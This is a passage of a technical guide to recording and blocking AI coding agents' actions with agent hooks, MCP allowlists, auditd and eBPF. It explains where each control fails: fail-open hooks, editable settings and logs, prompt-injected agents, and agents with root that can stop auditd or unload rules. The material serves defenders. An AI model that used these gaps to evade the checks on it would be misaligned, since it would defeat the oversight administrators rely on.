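# Client-side enforcement for AI agents with auditd, eBPF, agent hooks and MCP allowlists

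## How an agent's action reaches the operating system, and where a control can stand

An AI agent is a language model and a program that lets the model use tools to do things such as read files, run commands or call web services. Client-side enforcement means recording or restricting those actions with software on the same computer. On Linux, the usual means are agent hooks (programs that the agent's own code calls at fixed points, such as before an action), allowlists of approved tool servers, the audit service auditd, and eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating-system kernel. Administrators use them to review what an agent did and to stop some actions before they happen.

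Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot are familiar examples of agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A home-made script of a few dozen lines can also meet this definition. Whether home-made or commercial, an agent runs with the privileges of the person who runs it, so it can read, delete or send whatever that person can. By default, the operating system does not distinguish between them.

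### The model, the harness and the tool call

The model usually runs on its provider's servers. The agent's code on the user's computer is called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all code that runs between one call to the model and the next, including the code that assembles the prompt, runs tools and shortens the history when it grows too long. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

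A model cannot open a file. It produces text, and part of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments. The harness reads the request, runs the tool if its rules permit, and returns the result as text for the model's next turn. When Claude Code passes a call to an agent hook, the call has this form, among other fields:

```json
{ "tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": { "command": "npm test" } }
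```

Some tools belong to the harness itself, such as the one that runs shell commands (Bash) or the one that edits files. Others come from separate programs, and the harness finds and calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. These programs are called MCP servers. The harness starts a local server as a process on the same computer and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output. The local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the harness reaches it over HTTP. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

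### Ordinary users, root and the kernel

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and the memory. Every other program, including the harness, must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to access anything outside its own memory. On Linux, a process (a running program) uses `openat` to open a file, `execve` to run a new program and `connect` to reach a network address. The kernel then checks the request. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes this check in general terms as the operating system authorising requests from subjects, such as users and processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files and sockets.

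Each process runs under an account. When the account is an ordinary one, the kernel checks it against the permissions on a file or other object and refuses access if they do not allow it. Root, the administrator's account, passes nearly all these checks. Root can also change the kernel's configuration, for example by loading eBPF programs or altering the audit rules. Its processes make system calls like any others, but root can replace the code that handles them. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, so a process can hold one (such as `CAP_BPF`, which governs the loading of eBPF programs) without the rest.

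A process normally inherits the account of the process that started it. A process and all its descendants form a process tree. Canale and Soulis note that a running agent is often such a tree, with the harness at the top, then the local MCP servers, then the shells and browsers they drive.

### One tool call from the model to the kernel

The steps below show what happens when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a JavaScript project and the model's next step is to run the project's tests.

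1. The model's output contains the tool call shown above. So far nothing has changed on the computer.
2. The harness reads the call. It runs any agent hook that applies, checks its permission rules and, if they require it, asks the developer.
3. The harness asks the kernel for a new process and starts a shell in it, with `npm test` as the command.
4. The shell finds `npm`, the package manager of the JavaScript runtime Node.js, and starts it.
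5. npm opens the project's `package.json`, looks up the entry `test` under `scripts`, and starts a second shell with whatever text it finds there. It does the same with the entries `pretest` and `posttest` if the file has them.
6. If the entry is `node --test`, Node's built-in test runner starts, and by default it launches a separate process for each test file.
7. The test processes open source files, write temporary ones and perhaps connect to a database. Each of these is a system call.
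8. The processes end. Their output travels back through pipes to the harness, which puts it into the model's context.

With four test files, a single two-word tool call handled by the harness leads to roughly eight processes running beneath it: two shells, npm, the test runner and four tests. Together, these processes make thousands of system calls.

Those two words determined very little of what happened, which depended on the contents of `package.json` and the test files. The agent may have written both a few minutes earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `git commit` inside a script that the agent wrote at an earlier step. A check on tool calls would show only a request to run the script.

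Some tool calls don't produce a tree like this. A harness may edit a file from within its own process, in which case the kernel receives file operations from the harness and no new program starts. A call to a local MCP server is a message to a process that is already running, and that server makes the system calls. A remote MCP server does the work on another machine, so the local kernel handles only a network connection, usually encrypted.

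### The places for a control

The path starts with written instructions, which many projects keep in a file named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` that the harness loads into the model's context. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements in such files from 64 popular code repositories and classed 64% of them as policies, meaning that they require, forbid or condition an action of the agent. An instruction such as "run the tests before committing" only makes the behaviour more likely, because models do not always follow instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of rule files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

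At step 2, a control can stand in the harness's own permission rules or in an agent hook. Claude Code calls the event before a tool call `PreToolUse`. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the harness sends the call as JSON to a program supplied by the administrator or user. If the program returns a denial with a reason, the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the program returns nothing, the call is not approved and still goes through the normal permission rules. Filters determine whether the program runs. In Anthropic's example, the hook applies only to shell commands that begin with `rm`, so `npm test` would not start the program or appear in any log the program keeps. Whether the harness lets a call proceed when a hook breaks, known as fail-open behaviour, is a separate setting to check.

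The MCP allowlist doesn't apply to `npm test`, because the harness runs that command through its own shell tool, not through an MCP server. The list takes effect when the harness loads an MCP server. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any server, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, but an administrator can restrict this to an approved set. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced the same kind of list for Copilot, with entries that match a server by its web address, start command or name. Another option is an MCP proxy, a separate program that sits between the harness and the servers, reads each request and forwards those it permits. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, considers the protocol a natural place for a check because every harness sends its MCP calls in the same form. A proxy covers only MCP traffic,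 and the harness can bypass it if it has a direct route to the servers.

From step 3 onwards, the action consists of system calls, which the kernel can record or refuse. The Linux audit system reports the calls its rules select, and auditd writes them to disk. An eBPF program can do similar work with more logic of its own. Linux can refuse operations through the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, whose kernel hooks run before an operation takes place. BPF LSM lets eBPF programs use those hooks. Zheng and colleagues also list AppArmor, Landlock and seccomp, which restrict what a process may access or which system calls it may make.

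The last place for a control is outside the computer, at the remote service. If a test connects to a database, or the agent pushes its changes to a code host, that service controls what the credential in use can do.

| Position | Whose code runs the control | Who can change its settings | What it sees | Refuse or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nobody's; the model reads the text | Anyone who can edit the file, usually the agent included | Nothing | Neither; it can only persuade |
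| Harness's permission rules | The harness | The user; an administrator for managed settings | Tool name and arguments | Refuses before the tool runs |
| Agent hook | A user's or administrator's program, which the harness must call | The same, plus anyone who can edit the program | Tool name, arguments and session details, for the calls that match its filters | Refuses; can also keep a decision log |
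| MCP allowlist in the client | The harness | The user; an administrator for managed settings | Address, command or name of each MCP server | Refuses to load a server |
| MCP proxy | A separate program, local or remote | Whoever controls the proxy's account or machine | MCP requests and results on its route | Refuses; can also record |
| Kernel recording (auditd, eBPF) | The kernel, with a privileged service that stores the events | Root | The kernel events its rules select, from any process | Records only |
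| Kernel blocking (LSM, BPF LSM) | The kernel | Root | The operations its rules cover, without the prompt or the tool call | Refuses before the operation |
| Remote service's permissions | The service's operator | The service's administrators | Requests that carry the credential | Refuses; usually also records |

### What "client-side" means

A control is client-side if it runs on the developer's computer, even if its rules come from elsewhere. For example, Anthropic offers organisations "server-managed settings", which an owner edits in a web console and the harness on each developer's computer fetches and applies. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* therefore calls them "a client-side control", and warns that on unmanaged devices a user with administrator rights can modify the program, the file system or the network configuration. In the table, everything is client-side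 except the remote service's permissions and an MCP proxy on another machine.

Client-side controls divide mainly into those that depend on the harness and those that do not. The harness applies its own MCP allowlist and calls the agent hook, so if a developer installs a different harness, or writes a short script that calls a model directly, neither control exists there until someone configures it again. Copilot's allowlist applies only to Copilot clients, and Claude Code's only to Claude Code. Son points out that nothing in the MCP specification obliges a harness to run a safety check before it calls a tool. auditd and eBPF work beneath the harness and need no cooperation from the agent. They receive system calls from `npm` and the test files just as they do from any other program.

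Because of this independence, the kernel receives a request to open a file but has no record of why the model wanted it or whether the user asked for it. A refusal reaches the agent as a bare error code such as `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). Zheng and colleagues report that such errors confuse agents because they give neither the broken rule nor a way to comply. Their own system, ActPlane, returns an explanation with the refusal. It can also be hard to tell which processes belong to an agent. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a non-AI service, and that the structure of processes and connections alone cannot distinguish the two. In practice, the administrator has to identify the agent in advance, for instance by running it under its own account, so that a kernel rule can pick out its process tree.

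The security of a control inside the harness depends largely on which file holds the rule. The user's account can write to user and project settings files, so the agent's tools can too unless something else prevents it. On Linux, managed settings are in `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`, a system path that needs administrator rights to change. Anthropic's *Managed settings* gives them precedence over user and project settings, with a few exceptions where a stricter value from a lower level still counts. However, the user can write to `/etc/claude-code` on WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows, and, on Windows itself, to the registry branch HKCU, which Claude Code consults as a last resort. Where an organisation manages its devices, Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* rates settings on the device above those from Anthropic's servers, because the operating system can protect the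 file from the user.

The program a hook runs needs the same care as the setting that names it. Anthropic's example keeps the script in the project folder, which is fine for a demonstration. If the hook is meant to control the agent, the script should be in a directory that the agent's account cannot write to.

### Three cases

How useful a control is at a given position depends on what the agent might do. Three cases cover most possibilities: an agent that makes mistakes, an agent that someone else steers through prompt injection, and an agent whose account has administrator rights.

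An agent that isn't trying to evade the controls can still make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong directory or running a migration against the live database because a configuration file pointed there. Written instructions make such mistakes less common, and a permission rule or an agent hook catches those visible in the text of the command. The hook is especially useful because the model receives the reason for the refusal and can choose another approach. When the mistake is inside a script or test that the harness never inspects, only the kernel or the remote service can block it.

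In a prompt injection, a file, web page or tool result contains text that the model treats as an instruction, and the agent then pursues somebody else's aim with the user's privileges. Shah and Kathrotia mention a test on the InjecAgent benchmark in which an agent followed injected instructions in about a quarter of cases. The benchmark dates from 2024, so that rate is weak evidence about current models, but no reported rate would justify ignoring the problem.

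A written instruction does not reliably constrain a steered agent, because it is one text among others in the same context. The harness's rules and the agent hook still constrain the calls they cover, provided the agent cannot alter them. Shah and Kathrotia state this condition explicitly for their own audit design, assuming an adversary who controls what the agent reads but cannot modify the harness or its record store. Managed settings owned by root go some way towards making that assumption true, but a hook in the project folder does not.

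Son argues that hardening cannot secure a safety library inside the agent's process, because the library shares the agent's account and memory and the agent can undo whatever it does. The argument fits frameworks that import the safety check as a library and run model-written code in the same process. It fits a harness like Claude Code less well, because shell commands there run in child processes that do not share the harness's memory. Those commands still run under the harness's account, so they can change any file that the harness trusts and the account can write to. To some degree, they can also alter the account's other processes.

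The client's MCP allowlist keeps a steered agent from adding an unapproved server if the list is in managed settings and user additions are locked. It does not protect against injected text in an approved server's results. A proxy can inspect those results, and it remains effective against a steered agent if it runs under another account or on another machine and the servers accept connections only from it. Kernel recording and kernel blocking also remain effective, because an ordinary account cannot change their rules. Zheng and colleagues use this property by having a privileged process load the kernel rules before the agent starts, while the agent keeps only its normal capabilities, however badly it is steered. Remote permissions remain effective too, but only against actions the credential does not allow, so a steered agent can delete a repository if the developer's token can.

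With administrator rights, an agent can rewrite managed settings, replace the harness's program file, stop auditd or unload the eBPF programs. Anthropic's warning about users with such rights applies fully to the agent, because it acts as the user. Linux can lock some of these settings until the next restart, but an administrator can restart the machine. Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel and a compromised `CAP_BPF` capability from their threat model. Controls on the machine still help against simple mistakes, because an erring agent seldom tries to stop the audit service. Against a steered agent with full root, defenders can rely only on what is outside the machine: the remote service's permissions, a proxy on another host, and log records that have already left it. Root access weakens even the remote permissions, because the agent can read every user's credentials stored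 on the machine.

This case is more common than it sounds, because developers' accounts can often run commands as root through `sudo` without a password. Membership in some groups, such as the one that controls a container service, gives nearly the same power. The agent needs an account without these rights before anyone writes an auditd or eBPF rule. Otherwise, the agent could use them to disable the rule.

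### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such mechanisms since 1972. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a panel to study how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concentrated on the "malicious user", who already has legitimate access and can write and run programs, so keeping strangers out does not help. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) found that the systems of the day gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against deliberate attempts. An AI agent closely resembles this user because it also has legitimate access and writes and runs programs.

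Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every access against a table of permitted operations. The table has a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program), and each cell lists the operations allowed, such as read or write. The hardware and software that do the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

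Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not meet the requirements either, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine completely. Anderson considered the success of a number of penetration exercises enough to show that the system was not tamper-resistant.

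**Always invoked.** A written instruction does not trigger a check. The harness applies its rules once per tool call and runs the agent hook then too, if the hook's filters match. Neither runs again while the tool is running. Anderson's corollary is that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs belong to the security apparatus and must themselves meet the requirements. For `npm test`, this makes npm, the test runner and every package that the tests load part of the control on the agent, which few administrators would accept. The MCP allowlist applies when a server loads but not to what the server does later, and a proxy checks only the messages that pass through it. The kernel comes closest, since no process can open a file or a connection without it. However, its rules cover only the operations that somebody selected, and Zheng and colleagues claim only that every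 event delivered to a configured kernel hook is checked. A remote service checks every request made to it, but nothing else.

A control must be **protected from change** by the agent. The agent can often edit the instruction file, and Zheng and colleagues observe that agents increasingly maintain these files. Harness rules, agent hooks and allowlists meet the requirement when they sit in managed settings, the agent's account lacks administrator rights, and that account cannot overwrite the harness's program files. The last condition is easy to forget because many developers install a harness in their home directory. A proxy meets the requirement when it runs under a different account or on a different machine. Kernel controls are protected from ordinary accounts but not from root. The remote service meets the requirement in all three cases, as long as the agent has no administrator credential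 for that service.

**Small enough to check.** On this criterion, the ranking of the controls nearly reverses. The script in Anthropic's hook example has about a dozen lines, which a reviewer can read in a minute, but the harness that must call it is a large program that changes often. Before version 2.1.259, for example, Claude Code checked the servers in an administrator's fixed set against the allowlist. Since then, it has exempted most of them, and a server that only the allowlist had blocked starts loading with no notice to the user. An agent hook can also use a second language model to decide, in which case nobody can test it completely. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, many times the size that Anderson rejected. An eBPF program is short and the kernel checks it before loading it, but it relies on all the privileged code around it. Outsiders usually can't inspect remote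 services.

Son's work shows how hard it is to meet all the requirements at once, even in a new design. He wrote an experimental operating system whose kernel checks each MCP tool call. It has about 286,000 lines of code, about 194,000 of them in the kernel. Son reports that six of the 59 paths he listed from agent to system could still reach a resource without passing the check. The part of the check that judges meaning is a language model.

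No position on a general-purpose computer therefore satisfies all three requirements. Anderson allowed that the machines he had could come closer if users could only query a database and had no means of programming. The check can then be built into the query program, because users have no other way to reach the data, provided the underlying software contains no hidden entry point. An agent can be restricted in the same way. If it has only a handful of narrow tools, with no shell and no way to run code it has written, every action it takes is a tool call, and a check at the harness covers far more of what it can do. This no longer holds once the agent can run `npm test`, which can execute code it has written.

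## Logging and refusing tool calls with agent hooks

Claude Code can call an agent hook at more than 30 points in a session, such as the start of the session or a change to a settings file. Anthropic calls these points events. `PreToolUse` matters most for refusing actions. `PostToolUse` follows a successful call, when it is too late to refuse it.

### One refusal, step by step

In Anthropic's example, the model tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. An entry like the following registers a check. Here, the script is in a protected system directory instead of the project folder.

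```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "/usr/local/lib/agent-policy/block-rm.sh",
        "args": [],
        "if": "Bash(rm *)"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

1. The model's tool call reaches the harness, and the `PreToolUse` event fires.
2. The harness compares the matcher with the name of the tool. Both are `Bash`, so the entry applies.
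3. The harness tests the optional `if` condition against the tool's arguments. The command begins with `rm`, so the condition holds.
4. The harness starts the script and sends it a JSON description of the call on standard input. The script searches the command for the text `rm -rf`.
5. The script finds the text and prints its verdict:

```json
{ "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
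    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Recursive deletion is not allowed here" } }
```

6. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the reason to the model, which can try something else.

Mistakes in the matcher are easy to miss because they usually just keep the hook's program from running. A matcher made up only of letters, digits and a few separators must equal the tool's name. Claude Code treats any other matcher as a regular expression, which may match any part of the name. So `mcp__memory` matches nothing, while `mcp__memory__.*` matches every tool of the MCP server called `memory`. On Windows, Claude Code may send shell commands through a separate PowerShell tool, which a matcher for `Bash` alone does not cover. An agent hook that keeps a log should have no matcher, so that it also runs for new tools.

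Some material reaches the model without a tool call. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents into the prompt without running any `PreToolUse` program. To prevent this, Anthropic recommends denying read access to the file in Claude Code's permission settings.

The `if` condition uses the same syntax as those permission rules. Claude Code checks each part of a compound command, so `Bash(git *)` matches `npm test && git push`. If it cannot tell which commands a line will run, it starts the hook program anyway. Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for anything that must never happen. The script's own test is cruder because it recognises only one spelling of one command, and a program can delete files in many other ways. Checks on file paths are more dependable because Claude Code makes every path absolute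 before calling the agent hook.

### Verdicts, exit codes and failures

A program can return any of four decisions. `deny` cancels the call, and `ask` asks the user to approve or reject it. `allow` skips the prompt the user would normally see, but Claude Code still applies its own deny and ask rules. `defer` works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive session, and it pauses the call until the program that started Claude Code resumes it. When several agent hooks match, Claude Code runs them in parallel, waits for all of them to finish, and applies the most restrictive decision, in the order `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow`.

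A simple script can signal its decision with its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, even if the script also printed `allow`, and the model receives the script's standard error output as the reason. Code 0 means success, and if the script printed nothing, the normal permission rules apply. A script that only logs calls should therefore print nothing, because printing `allow` would remove prompts that protect the user.

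Other exit codes count as hook errors, which by default do not block the call. This includes code 1, which Unix programs commonly return when they fail. If a policy script crashes or its path is mistyped, every call therefore goes through to the permission rules, and the session shows only an error notice. Calls also go through when a script times out, because Claude Code cancels the script, discards its output and continues.

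Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can reverse this by adding `"onFailure": "block"` to the entry. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar option called `failClosed`.

| What the program does | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, `onFailure: "block"` | Cursor, default | Cursor, `failClosed: true` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits 0 with a denial in JSON | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
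| Exits 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits 1 and prints nothing | Goes to the permission rules | Blocked | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Runs past its time limit | Goes to the permission rules | Blocked | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| Exits 0 with broken JSON | Goes to the permission rules | Blocked | Goes ahead | Blocked |

In Claude Code, setting `onFailure` to `block` works for agent hooks that run programs or call web endpoints. It does not work for hooks that call an MCP tool, which still fail open, or for hooks that run in the background. If a script exits with 1 but prints a valid `allow`, the setting makes Claude Code treat the run as a failure and block the call. By default, Claude Code follows the JSON in that case and ignores the exit code.

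Failing closed means that one bug in the script can stop all work on every machine that has it. The default time limit for a program is 600 seconds, so a stalled check could hold up a developer for ten minutes before the call fails. A limit of a few seconds is more sensible for a check that only compares text. An administrator can test the option by pointing the entry at a script that does not exist and asking the agent to run `ls`. Claude Code should refuse the call and show an error that mentions `onFailure`.

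### Cursor and Codex

Cursor's *Hooks* describes a very similar arrangement. Cursor starts a program, sends it JSON and reads a JSON reply. Exit code 2 blocks the action, as in Claude Code. A general `preToolUse` event covers every tool, and narrower events cover shell commands, MCP calls and file reads. The reply's `permission` field can be `allow`, `deny` or `ask`, but Cursor does not enforce `ask` on `preToolUse`, so a policy that requires the user's confirmation has to use the events for shell commands or MCP calls.

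When agent hooks conflict in Claude Code, any denial wins, whatever its source. Cursor runs all matching hooks and, if their responses conflict, follows the one from the highest-priority source, in the order enterprise, team, project and user. An administrator who installs an enterprise hook in Cursor that always returns `allow` should therefore check that a project's own denials still work. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on remote machines, sometimes begin with a few read-only turns during which no agent hooks run.

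The `failClosed` option covers a program that starts and then fails, but not one that Cursor never calls. In August 2026, a user reported on Cursor's forum (*Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*) that the command-line version of Cursor on Windows had read files that the user's agent hooks should have blocked, apparently without calling any of the hooks. This is one user's report, but it shows why an administrator should test for a refusal after each update and not rely on the configuration file alone.

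Agent hooks in OpenAI's Codex became generally available on 14 May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026), from an independent site on Codex. As in Claude Code, the event before a tool call is `PreToolUse`, and Vaughan shows a reply with the same `permissionDecision` field. OpenAI states that Codex starts all matching hook programs at the same time, so one cannot stop another from starting. Before an agent hook runs, the user must review and trust it, unless an administrator installed it. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex asks for a new review when the script's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, changes. This helps if an agent edits an approved script, provided the user reads the new version before accepting it. Administrators should also test how Codex handles a hook that crashes or times out before they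 rely on its hooks to block anything.

By default, Cursor also loads agent hooks written for Claude Code. Cursor's *third party hooks* lists Claude Code's user and project settings files as locations for these hooks, but not Claude Code's managed settings. An organisation that uses both products therefore has to install its policy separately in each.

### Keeping users and projects from replacing the agent hooks

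An agent hook that must apply to all users and their agents belongs in managed settings. Claude Code combines the agent hooks from all settings levels, so a project can add its own but cannot remove a managed one. The `disableAllHooks` setting turns agent hooks off, but it affects managed ones only if it is itself in managed settings.

A managed file for the check above could look like this:

```json
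{
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "/usr/local/lib/agent-policy/decide",
        "args": [],
        "timeout": 5,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

With `allowManagedHooksOnly`, Claude Code ignores agent hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins that the administrator has force-enabled in managed settings. Without this setting, a managed denial would still take effect, but a project's agent hook could return `allow` to skip a permission prompt, rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs, or run any code its writer chose under the developer's account. The setting also blocks developers' harmless agent hooks, such as those that format code after an edit.

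An agent hook delivered through managed settings can stop running without warning. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranks the sources of these settings, with Anthropic's servers first, device-management policies second and the file on the machine third. By default, Claude Code takes nearly all its policy from the highest source that contains any policy setting. If an organisation keeps its agent hook in the file and someone later sets one unrelated option in the web console, the hook stops running. The `/status` command lists the source in use and the sources Claude Code skipped. From version 2.1.242, setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest source combines the policies from all sources. Another managed setting, `requiredMinimumVersion`, stops an outdated Claude Code from starting, which is useful because `onFailure` needs a recent version.

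The `ConfigChange` event reports changes to settings and skill files during a session. An agent hook on this event can log each change or block it from taking effect. A block applies only to the running session. The edited file stays on disk, and the next session will read it. Only the debug log records the block, and neither the user nor the model receives a message. An agent hook cannot block changes to managed settings, and the event does not fire when new settings arrive from Anthropic's servers. `ConfigChange` is therefore best used as an alarm for edits to user and project files.

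Other products have similar locks. In Codex, an administrator can set `allow_managed_hooks_only` in `requirements.toml`. GitHub Copilot loads agent hooks from its policy directory, `/etc/github-copilot/policy.d`, before all others. On Linux and macOS, root must own the files there, and other accounts must not be able to write to them. This rule guards against an administrator installing the right file with the wrong permissions. The rule is stated only for the files, but the program specified in each file needs the same protection.

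### The decision log

A decision log records each tool call checked against the policy, the verdict and the reason for it. An example in Anthropic's guide registers two agent hooks for shell commands. The first appends every command to a file, and the second refuses commands containing `rm -rf`. The hooks run in parallel, so the file includes refused commands but doesn't show which ones were refused. To record verdicts, the program that makes the decision has to write the log itself.

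Most of the fields come from the JSON that Claude Code sends:

| Field | Where it comes from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `time` | The program's clock | Puts events in order and helps match them to kernel records |
| `session_id`, `prompt_id` | Claude Code | Group the calls in a session, and those that followed one prompt |
| `agent_id`, `agent_type` | Claude Code | Identify a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task |
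| `tool_use_id` | Claude Code | Links the verdict to the result of the call |
| `cwd`, `permission_mode` | Claude Code | Show the working directory and how freely the agent could act |
| `tool`, `arguments` | Claude Code (`tool_name`, `tool_input`) | Show what the model asked for |
| `verdict`, `rule`, `reason` | The policy program | Show what it decided and why |
| `policy_version` | The policy program | Identifies the rules in force at the time |

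A program that also adds the user and host would write the refusal as the following single line, broken up here for readability.

```json
{"time":"2026-10-05T14:22:07.318Z","host":"dev-17","user":"mlopez",
 "session_id":"abc123","prompt_id":"7c1e02d4","agent_id":"a91f",
 "agent_type":"general-purpose","tool_use_id":"toolu_01XYZ",
 "cwd":"/home/mlopez/shop","permission_mode":"default",
 "tool":"Bash","arguments":{"command":"rm -rf /tmp/build"},
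 "verdict":"deny","rule":"no-recursive-delete",
 "reason":"Recursive deletion is not allowed here",
 "policy_version":"2026-10-01"}
```

If the program doesn't deny a call, it should log the verdict as something like `none`, because a permission rule or the user may still stop the call. A second record from `PostToolUse`, or from `PostToolUseFailure` if the call failed, shows whether the call ran. For shell commands in a Git repository, Claude Code can also give a `PostToolUse` agent hook a list of the files that changed while the command ran. Anthropic describes this list as best-effort and warns against using it to enforce a policy.

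Logging arguments requires care because commands can contain passwords, and a call to the file-writing tool includes the entire new file. A log can usually store the file's path, length and hash instead of its contents.

If the program writes the record before it answers, and refuses the call if the write fails, no call gets past it without a record, but a full disk will stop the agent. If it answers first, the agent can keep working when the disk is full, but the log can have gaps.

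An agent hook that runs as a program uses the developer's account, so the agent can alter any log file that the program can write. Claude Code can instead send the JSON to a local web service that runs under a different account and keeps the log. If `onFailure` is set to `block`, Claude Code refuses the calls when the service is down, so the agent cannot avoid being logged by stopping the service.

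### Elastic's collector, which approves everything

Elastic, a search and security software company, built a log of this kind for its own staff. Its *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs on 13 types of event. The script adds a line to a local file for each event, and software already on the machines sends the lines to a central database. In the first two months after the rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

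The script never refuses anything. Elastic wanted to see what its agents did without disrupting anyone's work, and expected developers to uninstall a tool that slowed them down. The script must still use events that can block, because Cursor's only event for file reads is one of them. Cursor waits for a response to these events, so the script returns `allow` as soon as it has read the input, and accesses the disk only afterward. If it crashes after responding, Elastic loses a log line and the developer notices nothing. The same script would be risky in Claude Code, where an explicit `allow` also skips the prompt that asks the user for permission.

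Elastic learned what normal use looks like. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, contrary to what its staff expected. Agents used more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users, which is useful to know before writing an allowlist. Agents also read `.env` files constantly, because projects keep connection settings there along with passwords. Blocking those reads from the first day would have interrupted a lot of ordinary work. With a baseline, Elastic can instead look for a sudden rise, such as twenty reads in an hour on a machine that usually has four a day.

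However, the collector cannot prevent harm. If an agent sends a key to a stranger's server, Elastic may find the command in its database, but only after the key has gone. Because the collector allows every call, its log also contains no verdicts or rules worth studying. To learn how often a proposed rule would have refused legitimate work, someone has to run it over the stored commands. For a first deployment, recording alone seems the better choice, with blocking added later for the few actions that are both rare in the baseline and hard to undo.

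Elastic also had practical problems. Cursor silently failed to run the script when its path contained a space. The deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no data arrived until users restarted Cursor, although Cursor's documentation says it reloads the configuration automatically. Elastic also had to decide how much to store. Cursor sends a file's full contents with each read event, but Elastic states that its script leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses. Only a small team can query the records, and before the rollout Elastic told staff what it would collect.

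Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove the configuration, and that users can edit the log on their own machine before it is sent. It treats an active machine that sends no events as a warning sign. This detects someone who switches off the collector, but not someone who deletes a few lines from the log.

### Prempti

Prempti connects a ready-made rule engine to the agent hook. It is an experimental project from the makers of Falco, an open-source tool that monitors running systems for suspicious behaviour. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, Prempti was introduced on 12 May 2026. It supports only Claude Code so far, with Codex support planned.

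When Claude Code is about to run a tool, Prempti's agent hook passes the call to a small program, which sends it to Falco through a local socket. Falco compares the call with its rules, and the program returns the verdict to Claude Code as allow, deny or ask. Prempti enforces the verdicts in guardrails mode, the default, and only logs them in monitor mode. CNCF recommends spending a few sessions in monitor mode and adjusting the rules before switching to guardrails mode.

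The rules use Falco's existing format with new fields for tool calls. The check on `rm -rf` could be written this way:

```yaml
- rule: Deny recursive delete
  desc: Refuse shell commands that delete a directory tree
  condition: tool.name = "Bash" and tool.input_command contains "rm -rf"
  output: Falco refused a recursive delete (%tool.input_command)
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
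```

The tag causes matching tool calls to be denied, and the model receives the `output` text as the reason. Rules in this format are easier to review than a script because each has a name and a description and contains no code. The condition still only searches for text, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's example.

The default rules require the user's approval for file access outside the project folder and block access to SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files. They also cover destructive commands, attempts to switch off the agent's own sandbox, and changes to agent hooks or MCP settings. Elastic's agents often read `.env` files, so the default rules will probably block some legitimate reads, which is a good reason to start in monitor mode.

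Prempti does not need root, so it is easy to install, but its service runs under the developer's account and keeps custom rules in the developer's home directory. An agent running under the same account could change those rules or stop the service unless another control prevents it. Prempti is therefore better suited to catching mistakes than to stopping an agent that an attacker steers through prompt injection.

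Like every agent hook, Prempti checks tool calls as the agent declares them, not the system calls that follow. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Falco receives the compile command and the program's name, but nothing about what the program does. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel instrumentation for monitoring the program's behavior, and describes Prempti as an addition to sandboxing, not a replacement for it.

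## Limiting MCP servers and tools with allowlists

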